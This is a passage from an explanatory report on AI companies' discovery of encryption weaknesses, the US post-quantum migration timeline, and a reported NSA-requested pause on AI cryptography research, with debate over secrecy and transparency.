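The government also ranked the problem high before the companies raised it. In June, Executive Order 14412 had made migration to new encryption a presidential priority because of quantum computers. Officials could support a faster migration without accepting any forecast about AI or taking sides on regulation. Competition with China is usually an argument against precautions, but it favored this one because a Chinese breakthrough would expose American secrets.

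For the last step, the agencies mostly had to tell people to carry out existing plans sooner. The June order gives agencies until 2035 to finish migrating, but their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA's own rules already set a deadline of 1 January 2027. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that in March Google had set 2029 as its recommended date.

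Having that plan ready is probably the main reason the public response was so fast. If the companies had instead found a practical attack on the lattice standards, specialists could have checked it just as easily and the same offices would have been responsible, but there would have been far fewer approved replacements to recommend. CIRG has asked for more standards based on different mathematics, which would also give officials a response they can use next time.

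### The pause that officials did not announce

The public remedy required almost nothing of developers, since the owners of computer systems had to do the work. This may have made it easier for developers to support, but the government had also reportedly made a private request of them.

Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not tell whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

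On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Several news organizations had reported a pause, and Sam Altman had said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when." Some kind of pause is therefore likely, though its terms are unknown.

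A short pause is defensible. A software company can often patch a bug within days, but replacing encryption takes years, and some of it is in equipment that nobody can update. A mathematical idea is also easier to steal than a model. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and finish it.

Critics object that other countries can do the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. By those figures, Anthropic had lost almost two-thirds of its lead in this field. Foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Industry leaders and independent experts argued that such controls would harm national security (Geller,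 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

Trump said in September that any slowdown would help China, yet by October his administration was apparently slowing some research partly to keep it from China. A pause of a few weeks, with a review date, would be easier to justify than an open-ended one that the NSA won't confirm. It would at least give defenders time to prepare for what rivals may discover anyway.

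### What the secrecy hides

Without seeing the findings, outsiders cannot tell which methods are weak, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, or what it would cost. They therefore cannot judge whether "no immediate and widespread threat" was a careful assessment or too optimistic, or whether the agencies should have spoken in September.

They also can't tell whether the NSA already knew. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes, so if it had found them first, it might have had reason to keep quiet. There is no public evidence that it did. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly.

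As a smaller step, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish cryptographic hashes of their reports to the government. This would reveal nothing yet, but it would let outsiders eventually check the reports against what officials told the public. Anthropic published hashes in April, when it withheld details of the flaws Mythos had found, so that people could later confirm what it had known. The joint statement of 5 December included no hashes.
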